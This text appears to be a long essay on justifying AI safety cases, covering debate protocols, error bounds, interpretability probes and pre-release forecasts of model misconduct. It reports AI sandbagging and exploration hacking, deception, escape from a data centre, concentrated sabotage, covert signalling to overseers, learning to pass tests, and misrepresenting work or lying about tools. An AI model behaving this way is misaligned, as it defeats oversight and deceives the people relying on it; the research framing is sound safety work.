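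For claim 2, they compare the debate with an imaginary investigation that puts every possible argument and counterargument to a judge. This investigation would be impractical to run, but they assume that it would mostly reach the truth and that a good debate gives the same result with far less work. This requires judges without large systematic errors. It also requires what they call stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the answer. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in a few of them do not change the majority result. An argument with a hundred steps, all of which have to be right, is much more fragile, because a 1% doubt about each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so the company loses some useful answers but does not get false ones.

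Claims 3 and 4 assume that the company retrains the agent often enough and that a few bad actions could not do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank, and they call their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle to claim 1 "mostly a hunch". They did not think the techniques of 2025 were enough to make a strong argument from the sketch.

### Many small steps

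Suppose 20 new kinds of question reach the agent over a year, and it gets every question of a new kind wrong until the company retrains it. The company retrains it after every 50 answers, and each retraining fixes the problem. The agent then gives at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 wrong answers, however many questions it answers. If each wrong answer wastes at most £100 of computing, the year's errors cost at most £100,000.

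This calculation assumes that the agent fails completely on everything new, so it doesn't depend on the agent generalising well. The assumption is as pessimistic as setting q at 1 for the untested inputs in the earlier formula. An agent that had learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin would lose reward as soon as the coin moved, and retraining could correct it. Instead of assuming good generalisation, the company needs to know that each error does limited harm, that someone notices the errors, and that retraining removes them.

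Buhl and colleagues use a more general bound, based on work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Leaving out a constant factor, the agent's total loss compared with a fully aligned one is at most

ρk√T + ρεT

where ρ is the most harm that one answer can do, k is the number of answers between retrainings, T is the total number of answers, and ε is the share of errors that training never removes. With ρ at £100, k at 50 and ε at 0.1%, the bound for a million answers is about £5.10 each. For a hundred million it is 60p each. The cost of learning shrinks as a share of the total, but the permanent errors go on costing 10p per answer. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simpler kinds of learning, and nobody has a comparable proof for large neural networks.

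Most of the permanent errors are the judge's. If the judge accepts a misleading statistical test, retraining teaches the agent to use that test more often. A company also couldn't show that ε is small by pointing to how few errors its debates had caught during deployment. It would be relying on the debates to show that the debates are reliable, like the company that had its automated grader grade itself. People would have to check a sample of the papers by some other method, such as repeating the experiments.

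### When one error is enough

Now suppose a single wrong answer could cost £1 billion. The bound on the year's losses rises from £100,000 to £1 trillion, which is no assurance. Retraining doesn't help if the agent's first serious error is to escape from the data centre, because the company can then no longer retrain it. Buhl and colleagues accept that claims 3 and 4 both fail when the stakes are this high.

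Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees of this type assume the learner can recover from every mistake, and essentially rely on it trying everything. For settings where some mistakes are irreparable, Plaut et al. multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has a high average, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

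Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, such a learner can do well in the long run even when its actions are irreversible, and will need help less and less often. Both results also assume that the learner can apply what it knows to similar situations. The argument therefore still needs a generalisation premise, though a smaller one, because the learner has to recognise an unfamiliar danger before it acts.

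Buhl and colleagues argue that the stakes are low because sabotage would take several bad actions. Suppose it takes ten, and that the agent performs 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. It would then perform ten or more bad actions in about one run in nine million. But a saboteur wouldn't spread its bad actions at random. An agent could behave perfectly for 999 runs and perform only bad actions in the next, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. Claim 4 therefore requires the error rate to hold within every run. Retraining partway through a run would limit the damage only if the debates revealed what the agent was doing.

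### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach, whose principle of induction Popper attacked, defended induction in a way that resembles continued training. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that an inductive conclusion is true, or even that induction will succeed, but he thought Hume had asked for too much. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if nothing else could, the patient has a good reason to have the operation.

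In the chapter *Probability and Induction*, he treats induction as a way to find the value at which a frequency settles, such as the proportion of ravens that are black. His rule is to guess that the proportion seen so far is the final one, and to update the guess with every new raven. If the proportion settles, the guesses must eventually get and stay as close to the final value as anyone likes, because that is what "settle" means. If no frequency ever settles, no method of prediction will work. Even a successful clairvoyant would be no exception, because the success rate of his prophecies would itself be a stable frequency that induction could find.

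This defence doesn't beg the question, because Reichenbach claims only that induction will find order in the world if there is any, not that there is. He justifies a policy of guessing and correcting, as the debate sketch does, without claiming that any single guess is right. He calls each guess a "blind posit", a bet placed without knowing the odds.

Neither defence guarantees anything about the next case. The next raven may be white whatever the long-run proportion is. If a bound allows 1,000 errors and the agent has made 300, its next 700 answers could all be wrong without breaking the bound.

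In other ways, the bound offers more than Reichenbach's argument. Reichenbach admits that a frequency might settle too late for anyone to notice, whereas the bound limits the losses after a stated number of answers. He also admits that infinitely many other rules reach the same final value. For example, a rule could add 40 percentage points to the observed proportion at first and slowly reduce the addition to zero. He prefers to use the observed proportion unadjusted, as the least risky rule, but his argument about the long run can't rule out the others, which may lead to very different predictions about tomorrow.

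Reichenbach's rule has its own advantage over the agent's training, because the actual colours of new ravens correct it, whereas the agent learns from a judge who may be wrong.

Norton objects that Reichenbach's comparisons hide the costs. In one of them, a man is deciding whether to cast his net in an unexplored part of the sea, and Reichenbach advises him to try. Norton replies that the fisherman loses something if fishing keeps him from finding food another way, and that a patient may reasonably refuse an operation with terrible side effects. Whether to take such a bet depends on the costs and benefits in each case. Norton adds that scientists use induction because they trust it, not out of desperation.

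His point about consequences applies strongly to an AI company, which can leave the agent switched off or give it less to do, so "nothing else could work" is rarely true of a product launch. But claim 4 is meant to meet this objection by setting out the consequences of a failure in one particular data centre.

### A system that changes after its tests

Continued training also means that a model's test results gradually stop describing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) observes that companies normally fix a model's weights before testing and releasing it. The tests then at least concern the same model that people use.

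The article imagines a programming assistant called CodeBot that learns from users' reactions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that giving in usually pleases people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The original test of its refusals no longer applies, even though nobody has attacked it. Testing it continuously might not help, because it could also learn how to pass the tests.

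The agent in the debate sketch learns from debate verdicts, not from users' satisfaction, so it wouldn't drift in quite this way. But Buhl and colleagues identify a related risk that continued training could make the agent more capable. If sabotage took ten bad actions in January, it might take only three by June, and the calculation behind claim 4 would be out of date. The company would have to repeat that part of the safety case as the agent improved.

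The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would trigger new tests once a model had moved too far from the version testers examined. A company using them would need evidence that a small change on its chosen measure means a small change in safety. It could get some by retraining copies of the model and testing how they behave.

### Later work on the assumptions

Buhl and colleagues do not beg the question, because they list their assumptions and make their conclusion conditional on them. Since 2025, researchers have found independent support for some of these assumptions, while others remain open.

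The assumption about obfuscated arguments has the best support. Buhl and colleagues had no proof yet that prover-estimator debate works, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved it for stable arguments. A reader can check the proof without trusting any model. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The theorem covers questions drawn from one fixed distribution, so applying it to deployment requires the sameness assumption from the 3/n bound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds in the worst case rather than on average, again only for stable problems.

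Even a worst-case guarantee applies only to debaters that play the game well. It doesn't show that training produces such debaters, so Claim 1 is still an open assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research in this area should put learning at its centre, since people who can't work out the right answers themselves also can't easily check that a model has learned to do so.

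Experiments on exploration have made that assumption look less safe. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. Some of them then resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while performing normally on others. Monitoring detected them, and training on examples of good answers quickly restored their performance. But these models stated their plans in their reasoning, and a company that turns to debate because it can't recognise good answers may have few examples to train on. The company would beg the question if it argued that the agent must have tried everything because its rewards had stopped rising, since the rewards of an agent that was holding back would level off too.

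Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the judges had much the same information. An experiment in October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found what its title states. This result gives some independent support for using human judges, but it counts against the sketch as written, which relies on a model to imitate them.

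Correct answers may not be enough for safety either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can often choose among several ways of winning, and use the choice to convey information unrelated to the question. The debater may convey very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent could influence its overseers this way without giving a wrong answer, so limiting its error rate would not limit the harm. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent slant across rounds, which reduces the problem but gives the overseer more work.

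No company can yet support these assumptions with a track record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate, or any similar method of oversight, in production.

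## Arguing from a system's inner workings: the moonrise example

The safety cases so far rely mainly on people testing a model's answers before release or correcting them afterwards. A developer could also look inside the model. If the developer understood why the model refuses to help with poisons, it might be able to work out how the model will treat such a request in Welsh before anyone sends one. Computer scientists have long asked whether such understanding can cover situations nobody anticipated, and one of their examples is a radar station that mistook the moon for a missile attack.

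### The false alarm of 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported what looked like Soviet missiles. Its radar had detected the rising moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that the radar's pulses had travelled 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, and that on the screens they looked just like echoes from something much closer. The radar could detect missiles about 3,000 miles away, and an echo from that distance takes only a thirtieth of a second to return. But because a radar sends out one pulse after another, a very late echo of one pulse can be mistaken for a prompt echo of a later one.

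Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. *Time* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, and notes that some versions of the story describe panic and others a calm check of the equipment.

The best evidence is *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the US Defense Department in 1975. The station had started work only five days before the alarm. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the system predicted no impact points for the supposed missiles, and the commands responsible for air defence and for the bombers both treated the alarm as false. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert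 Actions* (2012) also says that people quickly understood the report was false. The more dramatic versions of the story are therefore probably exaggerated, but the radar's mistake is well documented. Engineers later improved the filtering so that the moon would not set off the alarm again.

### What a proof of correctness leaves out

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith told this story at a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), he asked whether the designers could have avoided the false alarm by proving their software correct. Program verification means writing a specification of what a program should do and then proving mathematically that the program does it. Smith thought verification would not have helped, because designers who forget the moon when writing the program will probably forget it when writing the specification too.

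He gives the example of a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification requires two numbers that multiply to give the original. Someone proves that the program meets it, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They add a rule that neither answer may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. The proof was sound each time, but the specification left out something its author wanted.

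Smith proposed calling such proofs demonstrations of "relative consistency", because they show only that two descriptions agree. Both descriptions depend on a simplified model of the world, and the proof doesn't establish that the model matches the world. He thought simulations had the same limitation. If engineers test a radar against a simulated sky without a moon, the radar will pass. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later made a similar point in a column that egdaylight quotes, adding that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

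The people who assessed the alarm in 1960 could use facts that the radar's designers had left out. Smith mentions that international tension was not especially high, that the system was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

### A system that could handle the next moonrise

In November 2025, an alignment researcher agreed with Smith about program verification but argued that the moonrise problem is solvable in principle. Engineers might be able to prove that a warning system will very probably keep working in situations they never planned for.

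The researcher imagines a machine-learning system that predicts many kinds of data at once, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper reports of Khrushchev's travels. Engineers couldn't train it directly to recognise the start of a nuclear war, because they have no suitable examples. Hiroshima and Nagasaki would probably be misleading, and people who made up examples would leave out things like the moon. The researcher supposes that a system good at predicting this data will have developed its own internal indicator of whether a nuclear exchange has begun. The indicator might be a pattern of activations, perhaps one too complicated to find with today's methods. Engineers would locate it and connect the alarm to it.

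The case for trusting this alarm has one assumption and two properties that someone would have to prove:

- **Capability (assumed).** The system predicts raw data from the real world well, even when the data are unlike those it learned from.
- **A real pattern (to be proved).** The data contain a pattern that any better model must agree with, at least in the conditions where the pattern has predicted correctly so far. Einstein's theory of gravity agrees in this way with Newton's wherever Newton's worked.
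- **Convergent factorisation (to be proved).** Many different systems that learn the pattern will represent its key variable separately from everything else. Ideally these systems include the human brain, so that the machine's indicator matches what people mean by nuclear war.

Vehicles can illustrate convergent factorisation. Suppose all vehicles fall into two clusters, cars and trucks. A system whose predictions often depend on the type of vehicle will predict better if it stores the type in a form that unrelated information doesn't disturb. The same advantage would apply to systems with quite different designs.

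Manufacturers might later build vehicles of every size between a car and a truck. The distinction would then stop making sense for the new vehicles, whether a person or the machine was classifying them. The researcher accepts that the proofs would not cover such a case, but thinks the system could in principle detect that the old pattern had failed and call a human.

Nobody has proved either property for a system like this. The researcher offers the list as something concrete to argue about and is not sure it is complete.

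### What the capability assumption grants

The researcher states the capability assumption openly, but the argument could still beg the question if the reviewer doubted that assumption.

Suppose a reviewer accepts the capability assumption, that the system will predict radar readings well on nights unlike any in its training, and doubts only whether the indicator means what the engineers think it means. The two properties would then answer her doubt. But she might instead ask, as Smith did, whether the system will cope with the next moonrise. If the system can predict how an unfamiliar object's echoes will move, and that no explosions will follow, it can already do much of what she doubts. She would therefore need evidence for the capability assumption before it could reassure her.

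The two proofs would not remove the need for the capability assumption. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", so requiring better models to agree with past successes does not exclude either. The requirement does cover new cases in the same conditions, such as low speeds for Newton's theory, but someone has to decide which conditions matter. The capability assumption amounts to trusting the system to decide this correctly.

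The researcher justifies the assumption by arguing that a system that predicts badly in new situations is probably not very dangerous yet. That is plausible for an AI that might try to seize power, since it would need to predict the world to succeed. But it is a poor reason to trust a warning system, which can be dangerous because it is incompetent, as when the Thule radar misidentified the moon and reported an attack.

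Language models raise another difficulty, because accurate prediction does not guarantee good behaviour. A model could predict exactly what an honest assistant would say and then say something else.

### Norton's local facts

The assumption that a system predicts well in all sorts of new situations is close to a principle of induction for a single machine. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that inductive inferences don't need anything so general. He compares two:

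(1) Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.

(2) Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemistry textbooks infer the melting point of bismuth from samples, but nobody should infer the melting point of wax that way, even though the two inferences have the same form. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Norton says "generally" because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures.

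He thinks that every good induction is like the one about bismuth, in that a fact about the particular subject justifies it and no universal rule of inference could. He summarises this as "All induction is local." When Darwin argued from pigeon breeding to natural selection, for example, he relied on the facts that animals inherit traits and that both breeders and natural conditions affect which animals survive to pass them on.

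Popper's regress starts by asking what justifies a universal principle of induction. If scientists don't use such a principle, the regress can't start in that form. Norton therefore describes the problem of induction as dissolved, and thinks Popper's mistake was to share his opponents' belief that induction must have universal rules.

### Where the local facts come from

One objection is that chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike. They must have relied on some other fact to learn this, and critics can ask how they learned that fact.

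Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, answers several versions of the objection. John Worrall argued that tracing the support backwards eventually leads to a universal claim that observations alone can't justify. Tom Kelly imagined the moment just before people acquired their first inductive knowledge. They would have known only particular observations and what follows from them, and none of this seems to license any further inference. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn thought that the licensing facts would have to become more and more general, which would bring back something like Popper's hierarchy.

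In 2003, Norton suggested that the regress might end in "brute facts of experience", which Worrall and Kelly found inadequate. Norton gave a fuller reply in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2014), where he argued that scientists can begin by guessing the fact they need and using it provisionally. They must then find support for the guess or give up the inferences that relied on it.

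Norton also denies that this support must come from something more general. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz defended the conservation of energy by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. He found each time that when one capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. Each case rested on its own experiments, including James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Someone who keeps asking for the evidence will end up studying much of nineteenth-century science rather than a series of ever more abstract principles.

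Some of this support is circular. Einstein's equation E = mc² connects mass with energy, so evidence that mass is conserved supports the conservation of energy, and vice versa. Norton thinks circular support is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. The crystal gazer's argument leaves the matter undecided, because too many rival methods could be defended with the same kind of circular argument.

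This is a good reply to critics who think that support must always come from a higher level. It is less effective against Hume, because every experiment in the network took place in the past, and someone who doubts that the past is any guide to the future can doubt the whole network. Norton would answer that this person wants a single justification for all induction, and that none exists. He compares the demand to the search for a vital spirit that makes matter alive, which biologists gave up once they could explain the many processes that keep an organism alive.

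Norton wrote in 2003 that a licensing fact justifies an induction whether or not the scientist knows about it. He now separates what the evidence supports from what anyone is entitled to believe, and he says that Kelly's objection mixed them up. A regulator has to decide what to believe, so she still needs evidence that the licensing fact holds, as with Van Cleve's reliable methods.

### Bismuth or wax

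Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers could study the model that refused ten thousand English requests about poisons and try to find out whether its refusals are more like bismuth or more like wax.

If a single mechanism produced all the refusals, and it responds to the meaning of a request in any language, the developer has a local fact that covers Welsh. But the refusals might come from dozens of separate habits, such as reacting to the names of certain chemicals or to questions that sound like an exam. "Refusal" would then be one word for a mixture of habits, and the English results would be a poor guide to behaviour in other cases.

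A developer who thinks a single mechanism produces the refusals can test the idea. Switching the mechanism off should stop the refusals, and translating a request should leave the mechanism's activity much the same. The developer also has to show that nothing else in the network can override the mechanism, which is much harder because it is a claim about the rest of the network on every possible input. A model similar to the one that gave malicious answers only after a trigger phrase could have a refusal mechanism that works except when the phrase appears. It would pass both of the easier tests if nobody used the phrase during testing.

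Even partial evidence could help, because the earlier calculation gave a much lower bound if the model would fail on at most a tenth of the untested inputs. Experiments on the mechanism, repeated in several languages that the original tests left out, could support a figure like that.

People who study models have an advantage over people who study swans because they have a complete copy of the model and can change any number in it. Two models with identical test records may work differently inside, so Arvan's claim that interpretability cannot help is too strong.

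A researcher can beg the question by the name she gives a mechanism. Suppose she finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever someone asks about poisons in English, and calls it the "harmful request" feature. She then concludes that it will also appear when someone asks in Welsh, because those requests are harmful too. Her evidence supports only a narrower name, such as "active on these English requests", so in choosing the broader one she has assumed the generalisation premise.

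### Deception probes in new situations

Researchers have begun to test whether findings about a model's internals carry over to new situations. Many of these tests use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained the probes on simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

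This is independent evidence that what researchers learn from one set of inputs can hold for a rather different set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence. One weakness is the number of false alarms. Suppose a model gives ten million responses a day and 1,000 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 950 of these, but also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so the company would need a second way of checking them, as the people who received the Thule warning did.

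Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found clearer failures in *Liars' Bench*. They collected 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets covering different kinds of lie, and tested three detection techniques on them. The techniques consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially where a reader could not tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied, which is when a developer would most want to look inside the model.

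"Lying" may therefore be more like wax than bismuth, with one word covering several different things. A model that hides a trade may be doing something quite different internally from a model that misreports its own beliefs. If so, a probe's success on some kinds of lie doesn't justify a claim about the others, and researchers would need to find out which kinds share a mechanism.

### Findings that go out of date

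Even a well-established local fact about a model may not stay true. According to a short argument from 2026, induction works well on things that change slowly, such as swans and the solar system, which barely change while researchers study them. But AI companies are deliberately changing their models and the software around them. By the time researchers have established something about "language models", the phrase may refer to a different kind of system. Findings about safety would then hold only for a limited time. The problem would get worse as AI systems did more of the development of their successors, because researchers might no longer know how fast the systems were changing.

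The argument is weaker for a single model. Its weights stay the same after release unless the company keeps training it, so a finding about them can remain true as long as people use that version. But the finding may not hold when a developer applies it to the next model. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by November. A researcher who spent six months working out how Mythos 5 refuses requests would have finished after its successors were in use.

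On the same argument, safety methods range from purely inductive ones, such as behavioural tests, to purely deductive ones, such as formal proofs, with interpretability in between. Moving towards proof doesn't solve the problem of change, because a proof about one network may not hold for the next. A proof about either network is also open to Smith's objection that the specification may leave out something important about the world.

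Developers could repeat the important experiments on every new model. This would be practical if they could automate most of the work, though they would also have to check that the methods still worked. Alternatively, they could look for facts about training that hold across many models. Such facts would last longer but be harder to make useful. Norton found that principles meant to cover every induction become vague or circular when people try to make them true everywhere, and a claim meant to cover every model could have the same problem.

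## Forecasts of deployment behaviour checked against deployment

In the earlier cases, developers look for support for the generalisation premise. Popper thought that scientists could do without such support. In his account, they propose a theory as a guess, work out what it predicts, and try hard to refute it. A developer could treat "this model will behave acceptably in use" as such a guess. Before release, the developer would publish predictions that the model's real behaviour could contradict, and it would check them afterwards.

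### Corroboration and severe tests

For Popper, a theory gains corroboration by surviving severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. Newton's theory gave about half Einstein's figure, so the measurement could easily have gone against Einstein. Checking a horoscope that promises "a week of new challenges" is not a severe test, because almost any week would fit it.

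One of Popper's measures of severity compares two probabilities:

severity = P(result, if the theory is true) / P(result, on background knowledge alone)

Suppose a company's last model invented facts in about 270 of every 100,000 responses. If the company predicts that its next model will do so in fewer than 1,000, almost anyone would have expected that, so the ratio of the prediction's probability given the company's theory to its probability without the theory is barely above 1. If the company instead predicts between 100 and 150, people who know only the old model might give that a 10% chance. If the company's theory about the new model makes it 90% likely, the ratio is 9.

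By Bayes's theorem, the result also multiplies the theory's probability by this ratio, so a theory that started at 5% would end at 45%. Popper rejected that reading, arguing that a universal law covers infinitely many cases and therefore has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. His argument doesn't apply to a claim about one model over two weeks, because that isn't a universal law, but the company would still have to defend the 5% starting probability.

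A safety case in Popper's style would state the predicted rate, how and when the company will measure it, and which results would refute the prediction. It would also state what the company will do after a refutation, such as bringing back the old model until it finds the cause. Otherwise the company can decide afterwards that the failed prediction did not matter. A statement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" predicts very little, because hardly any observation short of a catastrophe would refute it.

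### Forecasting failures too rare for a small test

A clean record over n tests puts an upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n, but doesn't predict when failures will start. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this. Since responses vary, a prompt that a model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts that passed a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the method uses that difference.

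(1) Draw a sample of m prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, for instance by collecting many responses to it.

(2) Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

(3) Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of prompts that score at least as high.

(4) Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.

(5) If n prompts are expected in deployment, the forecast for the worst of them is the score on the extended line at S = 1/n, converted back to a probability.

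The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In this theory, the largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at the top end.

In practice, the line amounts to a simple rule. Write p as 10⁻ᵏ. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies k by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% (k = 3) and the tenth highest is 0.01% (k = 4). One prompt in 100 scores at least as high as the tenth, so it represents the worst of 100 prompts. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplied k by 3/4, and the forecast continues in the same way. (The real method uses all ten points, not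 just two.)

| Number of prompts | k | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% (forecast) |

An ordinary test that collected one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have found no failures. The forecast is that, among a million prompts, somebody will find one that produces a failure in about one of every twenty responses.

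To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the probability of one particular harmful sentence, the forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the first method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

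The method did much better on a more realistic measure, which looked for useful information anywhere in a response. Jones and colleagues found an average error of a factor of about 1.5 on one model. The error was about the same for multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown, when nothing in the small test had made the model favour the bad answer.

These were severe tests of one assumption, that the highest scores continue along the line. The bell curve started from the same data and did worse, so the forecasts could have failed. But the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source, so the tests could not refute the assumption that deployment resembles testing. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. A model that misbehaves only when it has access to a bank account would have elicitation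 probabilities near zero in every test without one, and extending the line would not predict the misbehaviour.

### Replaying users' conversations

OpenAI has tried to address the difference between testing and use by testing new models on real conversations. Its researchers first described the method in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

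The method starts with conversations that users had with the current model, with identifying details removed and each conversation cut off after a user message. The new model then writes the next response. Automated graders measure how often these responses contain each of 20 kinds of misconduct, and those rates are the forecast. After release, the same graders count the misconduct in the new model's real conversations.

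The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. Its predecessor in the comparison was GPT-5.2. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search.

| Kind of misconduct | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
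| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

By Popper's measure of severity, the accurate forecast for misrepresented work in this table is only weak evidence, because the old model's rate would also have been an accurate forecast. The forecast for lying about tools was risky, because it was three times the old rate, and it was almost exactly right. The forecast for calculator hacking was also risky, and the result refuted it. Williams and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it was 21 times as common as predicted.

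OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The method was also better at predicting whether misconduct would rise or fall than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its replays got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

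Predicting that every kind of misconduct will stay as common as it was with the last model takes much less work than replaying conversations, and it did as well overall. It is about the simplest induction possible. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replays would predict better for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. The replay predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but their average score was slightly worse. They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

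OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues registered the ones in the table after the model's release. They had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The team later found that it had entered the old model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This made the simpler baseline look worse, and the replays' apparent advantage disappeared once the team corrected its errors.

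None of the registered hypotheses set a rate of misconduct at which OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.4. One did make a refutable claim about the model, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 responses. In a sample of 700,000 responses, a behaviour that common should appear about 20 times, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The audit found nothing new. This supports the claim only if the audit would have noticed a new behaviour that occurred ten times, which Williams and colleagues assumed. Their main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

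### Explaining a failed forecast

Williams and colleagues blamed their simulation for the error about calculator hacking. Under Popper's rule against untestable excuses, they needed separate evidence that the simulation was at fault. They would have begged the question if their only reason for blaming it had been that GPT-5.4 could not have got worse.

The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the discrepancy explained most of the largest errors. By comparing those replays with replays of GPT-5.2 conversations, they estimated that with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This helps address the earlier worry that old messages might be a poor guide because users wrote them to a different model. For this release, the change in what users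 wrote mattered less than faults in the simulation, though it could matter more when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

The same graders produced the forecasts and the observed rates, so agreement between the two shows only that the replays predict the graders' verdicts. If the graders overlook some kind of lie, both figures will leave it out, and a better simulation would not fix this. Having people grade a sample of the real conversations would give a more independent check.

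### Later forecasts

OpenAI later included such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI admitted that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Those forecasts were therefore neither corroborated nor refuted.

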